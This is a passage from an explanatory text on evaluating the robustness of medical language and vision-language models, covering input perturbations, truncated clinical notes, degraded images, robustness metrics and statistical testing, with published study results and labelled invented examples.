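Suppose the referral note also contained the sentence "She came by taxi with her adult daughter." It has eight words, as many as "Breath sounds are faint at the left base." The testers run many cases like this one in three versions, with invented results:

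| Version of the note | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 90% |
| Without the irrelevant sentence | 86% |
| Without the examination finding | 78% |

Deleting eight irrelevant words lowers the model's score by 4 percentage points, to 86%. Deleting the examination finding instead lowers it to 78%, a further 8 points. Without the first deletion as a control, the testers would attribute the whole 12-point drop to missing information. They should also vary the order of the two sentences across cases, so that the same one is not always at the end. Replacing the deleted sentence with equally long irrelevant text would avoid shortening the case, but the new text could itself distract the model.

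Edits that remove no clinical information can have sizeable effects. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' questions in 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med-20B, a medical model. They added typos by inserting or replacing letters at 3% of the positions in the text, and extra whitespace by inserting one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. They also had a language model rewrite messages in an uncertain tone, with words like "maybe", or a "colorful" one, with exclamations and words like "really".

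For each response, Gourabathina and colleagues recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or other resource. They also reran the original messages and measured each effect relative to the ordinary variation between runs. The table shows the results for home management, averaged over the four models and both datasets. It also gives the mean length of the Reddit posts, apparently in words.

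| Change to the message | Mean length of Reddit posts | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra wrongful switches to home management (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 175 | – | – |
| Typos | 175 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra whitespace | 187 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 175 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 182 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 193 | 12.9 | 5.9 |

The colourful tone had the largest effect, but some of that may come from length, because it also made the posts about 10% longer. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because capitals changed the advice without adding words. If truncating the text changed 7 points more of these models' home-management advice, that alone would be weak evidence that the missing text mattered, since typos had as large an effect.

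Overall accuracy on the patient messages did not change, but wrongful reductions in care became more common. In a separate diagnosis test, typos lowered accuracy by 7.0% on written cases and by 6.5% in simulated multi-turn conversations.

These results have several limitations. Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, rewrote the messages in the two tones and also extracted the recommendations from the responses, though the researchers checked its work by hand. They had clinicians' answers for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also old models now, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

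### Clinicians and models on the same altered cases

Doctors may also respond to changes in tone and format, so a model that changes its advice is not necessarily doing worse than a person. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, using 200 cases and altered versions of them, 800 texts in all. For 100 cases from the cancer and Reddit collections, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone uncertain or colourful.

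The other 100 cases, from medical exam questions and dermatology, went through a process closer to truncation. One copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and asked questions. Another played the patient and was told to answer only what the doctor asked, in a single sentence. GPT-4 then summarised the patient's answers, so the summary could leave out any fact the doctor hadn't asked about.

The study calls its human readers clinicians, but they were 36 medical students. Three of them read each text and answered yes or no to the same three questions about home management, a visit and further resources. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med-70B answered the same questions three times each. For the conversations and summaries, the study measured changed recommendations with this formula:

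PC = (1/N) × Σ |tᵢ(altered) − tᵢ(original)|

Here N is the number of cases and tᵢ is the recommendation for case i, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each changed answer adds 1 to the sum, so PC (percent change) is the flip rate. It counts both harmful changes and improvements.

On the conversations and summaries, the students changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did. With summaries, the students recommended home management over 30% more often than with the original cases, and further resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations stayed mostly the same.

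Part of this gap in PC may come from ordinary disagreement among the students rather than from the summaries. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the original and altered answers came from different people, and any disagreement between them would count as change. The students agreed only moderately even on original texts. Ordinary disagreement would not push the recommendations in one direction, though, so the shift towards home management is stronger evidence that the format affected the students.

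The evidence is mixed on whether the summaries lost information. They were not shorter overall, and half were at least 15% longer than the original case. On average, only 39% of the original's words reappeared in the summary, which could reflect either omissions or rewording. If omissions made cases look milder, summaries that kept more of the original wording should have led to fewer recommendations of home management. Instead, there was a weak correlation in the opposite direction (r = 0.17 for the students). However, shared words are a crude measure of clinical content, because a summary can repeat most of a case but leave out the one alarming symptom.

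Conversation length is also hard to interpret. The students recommended a visit less often when conversations had more turns (r = −0.56), and the correlation was weaker for the models (r = −0.26). The researchers noticed that longer conversations contained more repetition, which may have made the cases seem less urgent. Alternatively, milder cases may have taken more questions to diagnose.

For changes of gender and tone, the study concluded the opposite, that models were more sensitive than people. It based this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the altered one. This is a questionable basis for the comparison because mutual information is limited by how much the answers vary. The maximum is 1 bit if a model says yes in half of all cases, but only about 0.14 bits if it says yes in 98%. The models nearly always recommended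 further resources and almost never recommended home management, so their mutual information on those two questions would have been low even if their answers had hardly changed.

### Withholding the indication or the earlier report

Radiology reports have named sections, so testers can remove text in a more controlled way. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes a model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. The model can take as input the current frontal and side views, the previous frontal image and report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections of the current report. The comparison section records whether the radiologist consulted earlier studies.

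Bannur and colleagues measured the value of an input, such as the indication, by removing it in two ways. In an inference-time ablation, they trained the model with the indication and withheld it only during testing. This measures how much the trained model relies on the indication, which is what a hospital needs to know if referral notes sometimes go missing. In a training-time ablation, they removed the indication from both training and testing, so the model could learn to work without it. A developer deciding whether to collect indications at all needs this second result.

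Testers also have to decide how to tell the model that text is missing. MAIRA-2 receives "N/A" in place of a missing section. The prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) leaves out the whole passage about the indication or the earlier study when that information is unavailable. A tester who gives MAIRA-2 a blank instead of "N/A" is testing how it handles an unfamiliar format as well as missing information.

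Withholding the indication also makes the radiologist's report a less fair reference for scoring a model. If a doctor asks about a collapsed lung and there is none, the radiologist will probably say so in the report. A model that was not given the request has no information showing that its report should mention this. Bannur and colleagues suggest that this explains MAIRA-2's low score on PadChest-GR, a dataset without indications. The model's output covered 51% of the sentences in the radiologists' reports, compared with over 70% on GR-Bench, a set from US hospitals. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the indication.

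Missing earlier reports create the same difficulty. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Bannur and colleagues used for their ablations, 88.6% of cases have a previous study, so many of the radiologists' reports probably contain remarks such as "unchanged". Without the earlier report or image, a model can only guess at these remarks, and it will lose points for omitting them even if it describes the current radiograph perfectly.

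A model may make up the comparison instead. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* explains that the reference reports used for training refer to earlier scans that the training input leaves out, so a model learns to write comparisons without having anything to compare. In the paper's examples, MedGemma-4B, trained without clinical history, compared the current radiograph with earlier ones that were not available. In the running case, such a model might write that the woman's effusion is unchanged when this is her first radiograph.

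Less text can improve a score. *CCD* (2025), a study of multimodal models that write radiology reports, added sections of the original report to the prompt, alongside the current frontal image. Adding the comparison section consistently lowered the scores, which the study attributes to references to earlier examinations that the model could not see. Adding the indication helped with some findings, such as an enlarged heart, where the F1 score rose by 6.90 points, but performance on pleural effusion tended to fall. The F1 score combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the model reports.

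If the score rose after a tester cut the comparison section from such a prompt, the rise would show that the section had been confusing the model, not that the model was robust to missing text. Testers who withhold either the earlier report or the earlier image should therefore state whether the model still receives the other.

### Cut text and what patients leave out

A tester who shortens a complete case knows exactly what was removed, but patients describing an illness often leave things out without knowing that they matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they were facing them at home. They had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at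 home to calling an ambulance.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

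| Set-up | Share of responses with at least one relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| Complete scenario given directly to the model | 94.9% on average |
| Model's suggestions in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Final answers of participants who used a model | Below 34.5% for each model |
| Final answers of simulated users | 60.7% on average |

The models suggested a relevant condition much less often in conversation with people than when they had the complete scenario, at least partly because information was missing. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information. In 7 of these, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In a test that presents a shortened case and allows only one reply, the model can't get the missing details this way.

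Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from roughly 69% in conversation to below 34.5% in the final answers has a different cause. Participants often left out a relevant condition that the model had suggested, and shortening the model's input would not reproduce this omission. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of participants who used a model. For the course of action, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants who used them were right in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly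 different from the control group.

Results on the complete scenarios also did not reliably predict which model would do best in conversation. Command R+ found a relevant condition least often when it had the complete scenario (90.8%) but most often in conversation (73.2%). The margins of error in conversation were about 6 points, so its lead there may be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, with the scenario in its instructions. As the table shows, these simulated users found relevant conditions far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none. The simulated scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real users would handle well when choosing a course of action, and did not predict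 which they would handle well when naming conditions.

All three models in the trial are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit. The trial involved members of the public and no images, so its figures do not apply directly to a doctor's referral note. Still, it suggests a more realistic way to shorten text than deleting the second half of a scenario. Testers could give a model the first messages that real participants sent and compare its answers with those it gives to the complete scenario.

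## How should the loss of performance be measured?

Testers run a model on the clean and the perturbed cases, then summarize the two sets of answers in a few numbers. Different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. As an invented example, a test has 200 yes-or-no questions about pleural effusion, each about a different patient, and half of the patients have an effusion. The testers add more noise at each severity level and record the share of right answers.

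| Severity level | Model A | Model B | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| 1 | 79% | 54% | 68% |
| 2 | 77% | 53% | 65% |
| 3 | 74% | 52% | 60% |
| 4 | 71% | 51% | 55% |
| 5 | 68% | 50% | 52% |

### Drops and ratios

The simplest measures compare the score on clean inputs, P, with the score on perturbed inputs, P̃:

Absolute drop = P − P̃

Relative drop = (P − P̃) / P

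Relative robustness = P̃ / P = 1 − relative drop

Between the clean images and level 5, model A loses 12 points and model B loses 5. Their relative drops are 15% and 9.1%, and their relative robustness is 0.85 and 0.91. *RemoteShield* (2026), a study of models that interpret satellite images, uses the relative drop. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses relative robustness and describes it as ranging from 0 to 1. However, *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) points out that relative robustness can exceed 1 when a model does better on the perturbed data.

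B does better on all three measures, but A gives more correct answers at every level. Even at level 5, A scores 68%, well above the 55% that B scores on clean images. These measures describe only the change in score, so a reader also needs the scores before and after it.

Guessing would get 50% of these questions right. B starts 5 points above that level and loses all 5, while A starts 30 points above it and keeps 18, or 60%. Subtracting the guessing score from P and P̃ before dividing therefore reverses the ranking, giving 0.60 for A and 0 for B.

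The extreme case is a model that answers Yes to everything, as LLaVA-Med-7B did in the chest radiograph study. Here it would score 50% at every level, which gives a relative robustness of 1. Testers can expose such a model by comparing it with simple baselines. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing medical question answering, includes two such baselines, one using models trained without images and the other using each question's most frequent answer in the training set. On closed questions in OVQA, a set of orthopaedic images, the most frequent answer was right 73.6% of the time, so a fine-tuned model with 75% accuracy would have learned very little from the images.

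### Mean corruption error

Fog hides more of a photograph than a change in brightness, so a plain average of errors gives the hardest corruptions the most influence. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the ImageNet-C study, corrected for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. For a corruption type c, with E as the error rate at severity level s:

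CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(reference, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over all corruption types, and lower is better. The invented test has only one type, and the error rates at its five levels add up to 131 points for A, 240 for B and 200 for the reference model. Dividing by the reference model's total gives an mCE of 65.5% for A and 120% for B, so A does better on this measure.

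The same paper also defines a relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. Subtracting each model's clean error at every level leaves 31 points for A, 15 for B and 50 for the reference model. Dividing by the reference model's 50 points gives a relative mCE of 62% for A and 30% for B, which puts B ahead again.

Both versions depend on the reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, while Imam and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16, a general vision-language model, so an mCE of 80% in one study cannot be compared with 80% in the other. Corruptions on which the reference model makes few errors also get extra weight, because those errors are the denominator. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had a slightly lower error than AlexNet on clean images but an mCE of 104.4%. About half of the excess over 100% came from JPEG compression, where SqueezeNet made 34% more errors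 than AlexNet.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a mild blur leaves model A's accuracy at exactly 80%. Matching each blurred case to its clean version could still show this:

| | Right after blur | Wrong after blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on clean image | 145 | 15 |
| Wrong on clean image | 15 | 25 |

The absolute drop is zero, but 30 of the 200 patients get a different answer, so the flip rate is 15%. If the questions had more than two possible answers, some of the 25 cases in the last cell might also have changed from one wrong answer to another, and the flip rate could be as high as 27.5%.

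In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern after compressing language models to make them cheaper to run. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised their figures for multiple-choice questions by 20–40%.

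According to Dutta and colleagues, the balance arises because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. In one test, compression changed 5.0% of Llama2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The same could happen when noise disturbs the input instead of the model, but they did not test that.

Flip rates are hard to compare between models of different accuracy, because accuracy limits how many answers can change. A lost 12 points at level 5, so at least 12% of its answers must have changed. At most 52% can have changed, because A was wrong in 20% of cases on the clean run and 32% at level 5, and an answer that changed must have been wrong at least once. For B the possible range is 5% to 95%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a similar ceiling for tests that reorder the answer options. It also reports that reordering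 changed a closed model's answers about as often as asking again in the same order, which is another reason to repeat the clean run.

Papers also count flips differently. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reworded questions about chest X-rays and counted a flip if at least one of several wordings changed the answer. If each of four wordings independently changed 5% of answers, 18.5% of questions would count as flips. They also caution against taking a low flip rate as evidence that a model uses the image well. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B flipped less often than MedGemma-4B, but it more often gave the same answer when a blank image replaced the original (85.0% against 66.4%).

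The direction of the flips matters for patients. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) sorts flips into three groups: right to wrong, wrong to right, and changes to "unsure". A high share of wrong-to-right flips isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that starts with many wrong answers can correct more of them by chance.

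### Abstentions and rankings

The abstention rate is the number of abstentions divided by the number of cases. Suppose A's 136 right answers at level 5 come with 40 abstentions and 24 wrong answers. Its accuracy over all cases is 68%, but it is right in 85% of the 160 cases it answers. A model with 136 right and 64 wrong answers also scores 68%, but it gives 40 more wrong answers. Testers therefore need to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

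Dropping abstentions from the data hides them. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of responses as unparseable, including refusals and replies such as "cannot determine". Their flip rate therefore leaves out cases where a model switches from an answer to such a reply after the wording changes.

A model that abstains on everything would also have a high abstention rate on bad images. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* corrects for this by subtracting the abstention rate on real images from the average rate on blank, unrelated or missing ones. A model that abstains in 70% of cases without a valid image and in 65% of cases with one scores only 5 points.

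Retrieval systems rank a collection of reports by how well each one matches a given radiograph. The usual score is R@K, the share of radiographs whose own report appears among the top K. If noise moves that report from rank 1 to rank 4, R@1 falls but R@5 stays the same. A fall from rank 6 to rank 600 changes neither. The median change in rank is more informative, but it depends on the size of the collection, because rank 40 is poor among 50 reports and good among 50,000. A lower rank may also be harmless if the reports now above the radiograph's own describe the same findings.

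### What an average mixes together

The measured drop depends on which severity levels the testers include, even when the model and the type of noise stay the same. A's average drop is 6.2 points over all five levels. It would be 3.3 points if the testers had stopped at level 3, and 12 points if they had used only level 5, as the main text of *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* does.

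The mix of perturbation types can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A loses 12 points with any kind of noise and 2 with any kind of blur, while model C loses 6 with either. In a benchmark with three kinds of noise and one of blur, A loses 9.5 points on average and C loses 6, so C looks more robust. With one kind of noise and three of blur, A's average loss is only 4.5 points, so A looks more robust. An average would have a clear clinical meaning if its weights matched how often each fault occurs in the hospital where the model would be used. Without such weights, separate results for each type and level of perturbation are more useful than an average.

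*VLM-RobustBench* adds measures that show losses an average can hide. The worst-case drop is the largest drop across its 133 perturbation settings. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. A loses more than its threshold of 8 points at levels 4 and 5, while B never loses more than its threshold of 5.5 points, so this measure again favours B, the weaker model.

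Chance also inflates the worst case. With 200 cases and the 15 flips in each direction described above, the drop has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If 133 independent settings had no real effect, the largest measured drop would typically be around 7 points.

### Scoring free text

When a model writes a sentence or a report, testers need a way to score how well it matches the reference. BLEU, a common score from machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words that the two texts share and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "There is no pleural effusion on the left," the output "There is pleural effusion on the left" gets a BLEU of 0.61, although it reports an effusion that the patient does not have. The output "No fluid around the left lung" is correct but shares no sequence of three words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0 in the basic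 version of the score.

Text scores show the same weakness on actual reports. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) deliberately altered spine MRI reports. Rewording them without changing the meaning lowered BLEU by 14.2%, while reversing a negation lowered the text scores by only 6.6% and swapping an anatomical location by 5.3%. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives other examples of small edits with large consequences, such as a tumour of 4 cm instead of 8 cm, or oedema that has "worsened" instead of "improved". BLEU might therefore fall less if noise made a model drop the word "no" from its reports than if noise only changed the model's style.

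Testers can instead extract the findings from both texts and compare them. *RadSight* (2026) does this with an F1 score over disease labels and with RaTEScore, which compares medical terms and penalises mismatched negation. Testers can also have a language model judge the answer, but its judgements may not agree with people's.

Kahl and colleagues tested this with five human raters. They drew 100 open-ended questions from each of three datasets, all questions on which a model's answer did not exactly match the reference. They had the raters and several language models score the answers, and also calculated word-matching scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1. It compares the number of pairs of answers that two sets of scores put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

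Gemma, a general language model from Google that gave each answer one to five stars, agreed best with the raters overall. On SLAKE, a set of mixed radiology images, its tau was 0.15 higher than the best word-matching score's, and on OVQA it was 0.21 higher. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions, the word-matching scores were ahead by 0.03 to 0.08. Answers there are lists of labels from a fixed set, so matching words works well. Language models specialised for medicine or for grading were among the worst judges.

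These results support cautious use of a judge like Gemma for open-ended answers. A judge can rank most answers as people would and still miss an occasional lost "no", which would barely lower tau. Testers could check for this by reversing the negation in a sample of correct answers and counting how many the judge still accepts. Kahl and colleagues recommend a new rater study for each new use.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

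Because every perturbed case has a clean version, testers can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the cases that switched between right and wrong. If b cases turned wrong and c turned right, the p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each direction were equally likely. Under that assumption, (b − c)²/(b + c) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when b + c is large.

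At level 5, A has 24 fewer right answers than on clean images. If 30 answers turned wrong and 6 turned right, the exact p-value from McNemar's test is about 0.00007, so chance alone would rarely produce such a loss. B has 10 fewer right answers. If 22 turned wrong and 12 turned right, the p-value is 0.12, so chance could easily produce a loss of this size. This doesn't show that B is robust, because a test with 200 cases can miss a real loss of 5 points. If 15 answers turned wrong and 15 turned right, the p-value would be 1 even though 30 answers changed, because McNemar's test detects only a net change.

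An interval gives more information than a p-value. Researchers often calculate one with the bootstrap. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the drop. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For A's drop of 12 points, the interval would run from roughly 6 to 18.

This assumes 200 different patients. If the 200 questions came from 50 patients, with four questions each, one unusual radiograph could affect four answers. The software should then draw whole patients, with all their questions. If the changes within a patient had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to about 3 to 21 points. The problem is common. For example, the benchmark by Sadanandan and Behzadan has 26,850 questions about 9,785 images.

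Random perturbations add another source of variation. Two draws of noise with the same σ can alter the same fracture line differently, so testers should repeat the run with several random seeds. Khoramfar and colleagues did this when they shuffled the slices of brain MRI scans. On one type of scan, MedGemma-27B had flip rates of 57.8%, 51.1% and 48.9% with three different shuffles. They report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst case. Running five noise seeds on 200 patients still gives a sample of 200 patients, not 1,000, so the bootstrap should keep all seeds for a patient together.

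### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A doctor may rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

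n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the number in all bins. If A states 80% confidence for every answer, its ECE is 0 on clean images, but if it still states 80% at level 5, its ECE rises to 0.12. This could realistically happen. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* reports that confidence did not fall even when the real mammogram was replaced.

A model's calibration can fail while its ranking of cases stays useful. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.63) between the loss of calibration and the loss of ability to separate the classes. A test that reports only AUC would miss part of the loss of performance. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it can hide a failure on one corruption type by averaging it with results on the others. *Know What You do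 Not Know* (2025) therefore plots confidence against accuracy separately for each corruption type, pooling the severity levels because a single level left too few answers in some bins.

### From a drop to missed cases

To know how many patients a drop in performance would affect, a hospital needs the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Many models produce a score, which a fixed threshold turns into Yes or No. Testers should choose the threshold on clean images and keep it fixed, as a hospital would. Suppose noise lowers every score by 0.15. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients does, but the model now misses a patient with an effusion whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, below a threshold of 0.50. Choosing a new threshold for the noisy images would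 hide this error.

If a share π of patients has the disease, then among 1,000 patients:

Missed cases = 1,000 × π × (1 − sensitivity)

False alarms = 1,000 × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented test, half of the patients have an effusion, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A's fall from 80% to 68% could come mainly from missed effusions or mainly from false alarms. The table applies both possibilities to a hospital where 10% of patients have an effusion.

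| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, clean | 80% | 80% | 20 | 180 |
| A, level 5, mostly missed effusions | 60% | 76% | 40 | 216 |
| A, level 5, mostly false alarms | 76% | 60% | 24 | 360 |
| B, clean | 55% | 55% | 45 | 405 |
| B, level 5 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 |

The same 12-point drop can mean 20 more missed effusions or only 4. B misses 5 more than it does on clean images, but it still misses more effusions in total than A does in either version.

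These counts are imprecise because the test includes only 100 patients with an effusion. A sensitivity of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, or 30 to 50 missed cases per 1,000 patients. The counts also apply only if every radiograph has level 5 noise. If one in twenty does and the rest are clean, A misses one additional effusion per 1,000 patients instead of 20.

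## How do vision-language models and clinicians perform on degraded images?

In published tests, vision-language models' loss of accuracy on degraded medical images ranges from none measurable to more than half. Some of the smallest losses come from models that could hardly interpret the clean images.

### Models that match images with descriptions

In 2025, Imam and colleagues tested five CLIP-type models on MediMeta-C. These models convert the image and a short description of each possible diagnosis into lists of numbers, then pick the description whose numbers best match the image's. CLIP (2021) was trained on 400 million everyday images with captions, while MedCLIP (2022), BioMedCLIP (2023) and UniMedCLIP (2025) were trained on medical images and text. The researchers made the fifth model, RobustMedCLIP, by adapting BioMedCLIP.

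The table compares CLIP, the oldest model, with RobustMedCLIP, the adapted one. The figures for corrupted images are averages over seven perturbations at five severity levels. The last two columns give RobustMedCLIP's error as a percentage of CLIP's, and the final column is RobustMedCLIP's mCE.

| Images | CLIP, clean | CLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted | Relative error, clean | Relative error, corrupted |
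| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood cells (8 classes) | 17.8% | 18.4% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 24.3% | 70.1% |
| Mammograms (2) | 41.1% | 42.2% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Chest X-rays (3) | 37.5% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 50.8% | 62.6% | 78.0% |
| Photographs of the retina (2) | 78.3% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 71.6% | 95.0% | 134.1% |
| OCT scans (4) | 24.3% | 24.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% | 42.7% | 69.0% |

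CLIP's accuracy hardly changed when images were degraded, but on most of these datasets it was already near or below chance on clean images. The other unadapted models had the same problem. On clean chest X-rays, CLIP, BioMedCLIP and UniMedCLIP all scored exactly 37.50% (234 of 624), which would be unlikely unless each model gave nearly every radiograph the same label. UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% on clean mammograms and under each of the seven perturbations, so its relative robustness was a perfect 1.

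Some of RobustMedCLIP's results have the same explanation. UniMedCLIP's fixed answer was apparently right for 129 of the 326 mammograms, so the opposite fixed answer would be right for the other 197, or 60.4%. RobustMedCLIP had the best mCE of the five models on this dataset, and its accuracy stayed almost constant under corruption, but it got only 198 clean images right, one more than a model that always gave the opposite answer. On the retinal photographs, the better fixed answer would score about 79.1% by a similar calculation, just below RobustMedCLIP's clean score.

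RobustMedCLIP had clearly learned something from the images of the remaining three types, blood cells, chest X-rays and OCT scans, and its scores on them fell by 37, 10 and 20 percentage points respectively. The scores depended heavily on the type of damage. On blood cells, it scored 67.6% after changes in brightness and 64.1% after zoom blur, but only 24.1% after pixelation and 19.1% after impulse noise.

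Imam and colleagues call their adaptation few-shot, which usually means learning from a handful of examples. Here it meant 10% of each training set, or about 1,200 blood cell images and 9,000 OCT scans, all clean. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added numbers, in this case about 1% of the total. They also tried smaller shares of the blood cell images:

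| Share of training images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% |

Going from 1% to 10% raised accuracy by almost 34 points on clean images but by less than 12 on corrupted ones. The last step, from 7% to 10%, improved accuracy on clean images and slightly reduced it on corrupted ones. So the adaptation mostly taught the model to recognise blood cells. The adapted model was more accurate on corrupted images than the unadapted models, which had no such training in this study, but most of its gain on clean images did not carry over to corrupted ones.

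### Models that answer questions and locate findings

In MedFM-Robust (2026), Cui and colleagues tested five models that write their answers. Three are medical (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5) and two are general (GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Gemini-2.5-flash, from 2025). The models answered questions and wrote captions without further training for those tasks (zero-shot). The researchers trained the medical models with LoRA before testing them on grounding.

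On the questions, Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 67.0%, but it also had the largest drop when the images were degraded, falling 36.1 points to 30.9%. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma lost 3.1 points, the least of the five models.

The medical models' apparent robustness may have explanations other than medical training. The general models were more accurate on clean images, so their accuracy had further to fall. Gemini-2.5-flash may also have declined to answer when the image was poor, which would count as an error here, as GPT-4o's refusals did in the study by Gu and colleagues.

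Gemini's drop is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Motion blur and Gaussian blur were the most harmful perturbations for question answering, with drops of around 8 points each. But if MedGemma's 3.1-point drop was the smallest, Gemini's drop would bring the average over all five models and all perturbations to at least 10 points. That average can't be larger than the drop from the most harmful perturbation, so the two results must cover different models or severity levels.

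Performance fell most on grounding, where a model must draw a box around the right part of the image. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. On degraded images, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and that of MedGemma-1.5, a newer version from early 2026, fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. The general models, which had no training for this task, scored only 0–10% on clean images.

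Cui and colleagues attribute the fragility of grounding to the fine-tuning. This is plausible, but their study changed the task and the training together. It tested no model on question answering after LoRA training, and no general model without that training could do grounding well enough for a drop in its performance to be informative. The scoring rule also makes grounding sensitive to small errors. A box of the right size counts as wrong if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

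The same paper's tests of models that outline structures give better evidence on fine-tuning, because the task stayed the same and only the training method varied. The score, from 0 to 1, measured the overlap between the model's outline and the true one. Perturbation lowered it by 0.048 on average after LoRA and by 0.025 after full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model. However, most of this gap came from one of the two models, SAM-Med2D. Under the general perturbations, its score fell by 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM's fell by 0.025 and 0.021. The risk of using LoRA may therefore depend on the model, and for some it may be very small.

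Imam and colleagues present LoRA as a way to improve robustness. Their results and these are both consistent with an adapted model that is much better on clean images and somewhat better on damaged ones. The two papers seem to conflict because they emphasise different quantities. RobustMedCLIP also lost many points under corruption, but Imam and colleagues stress that its final accuracy was usually higher than that of the unadapted models.

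### What 500 samples allow

Cui and colleagues drew 500 samples for the three tasks but don't make clear whether they mean 500 per task or 500 in total. An accuracy of 67% has a 95% interval of about ±4 points if each task had 500 questions, and about ±7 points if the 500 were split evenly across the three tasks.

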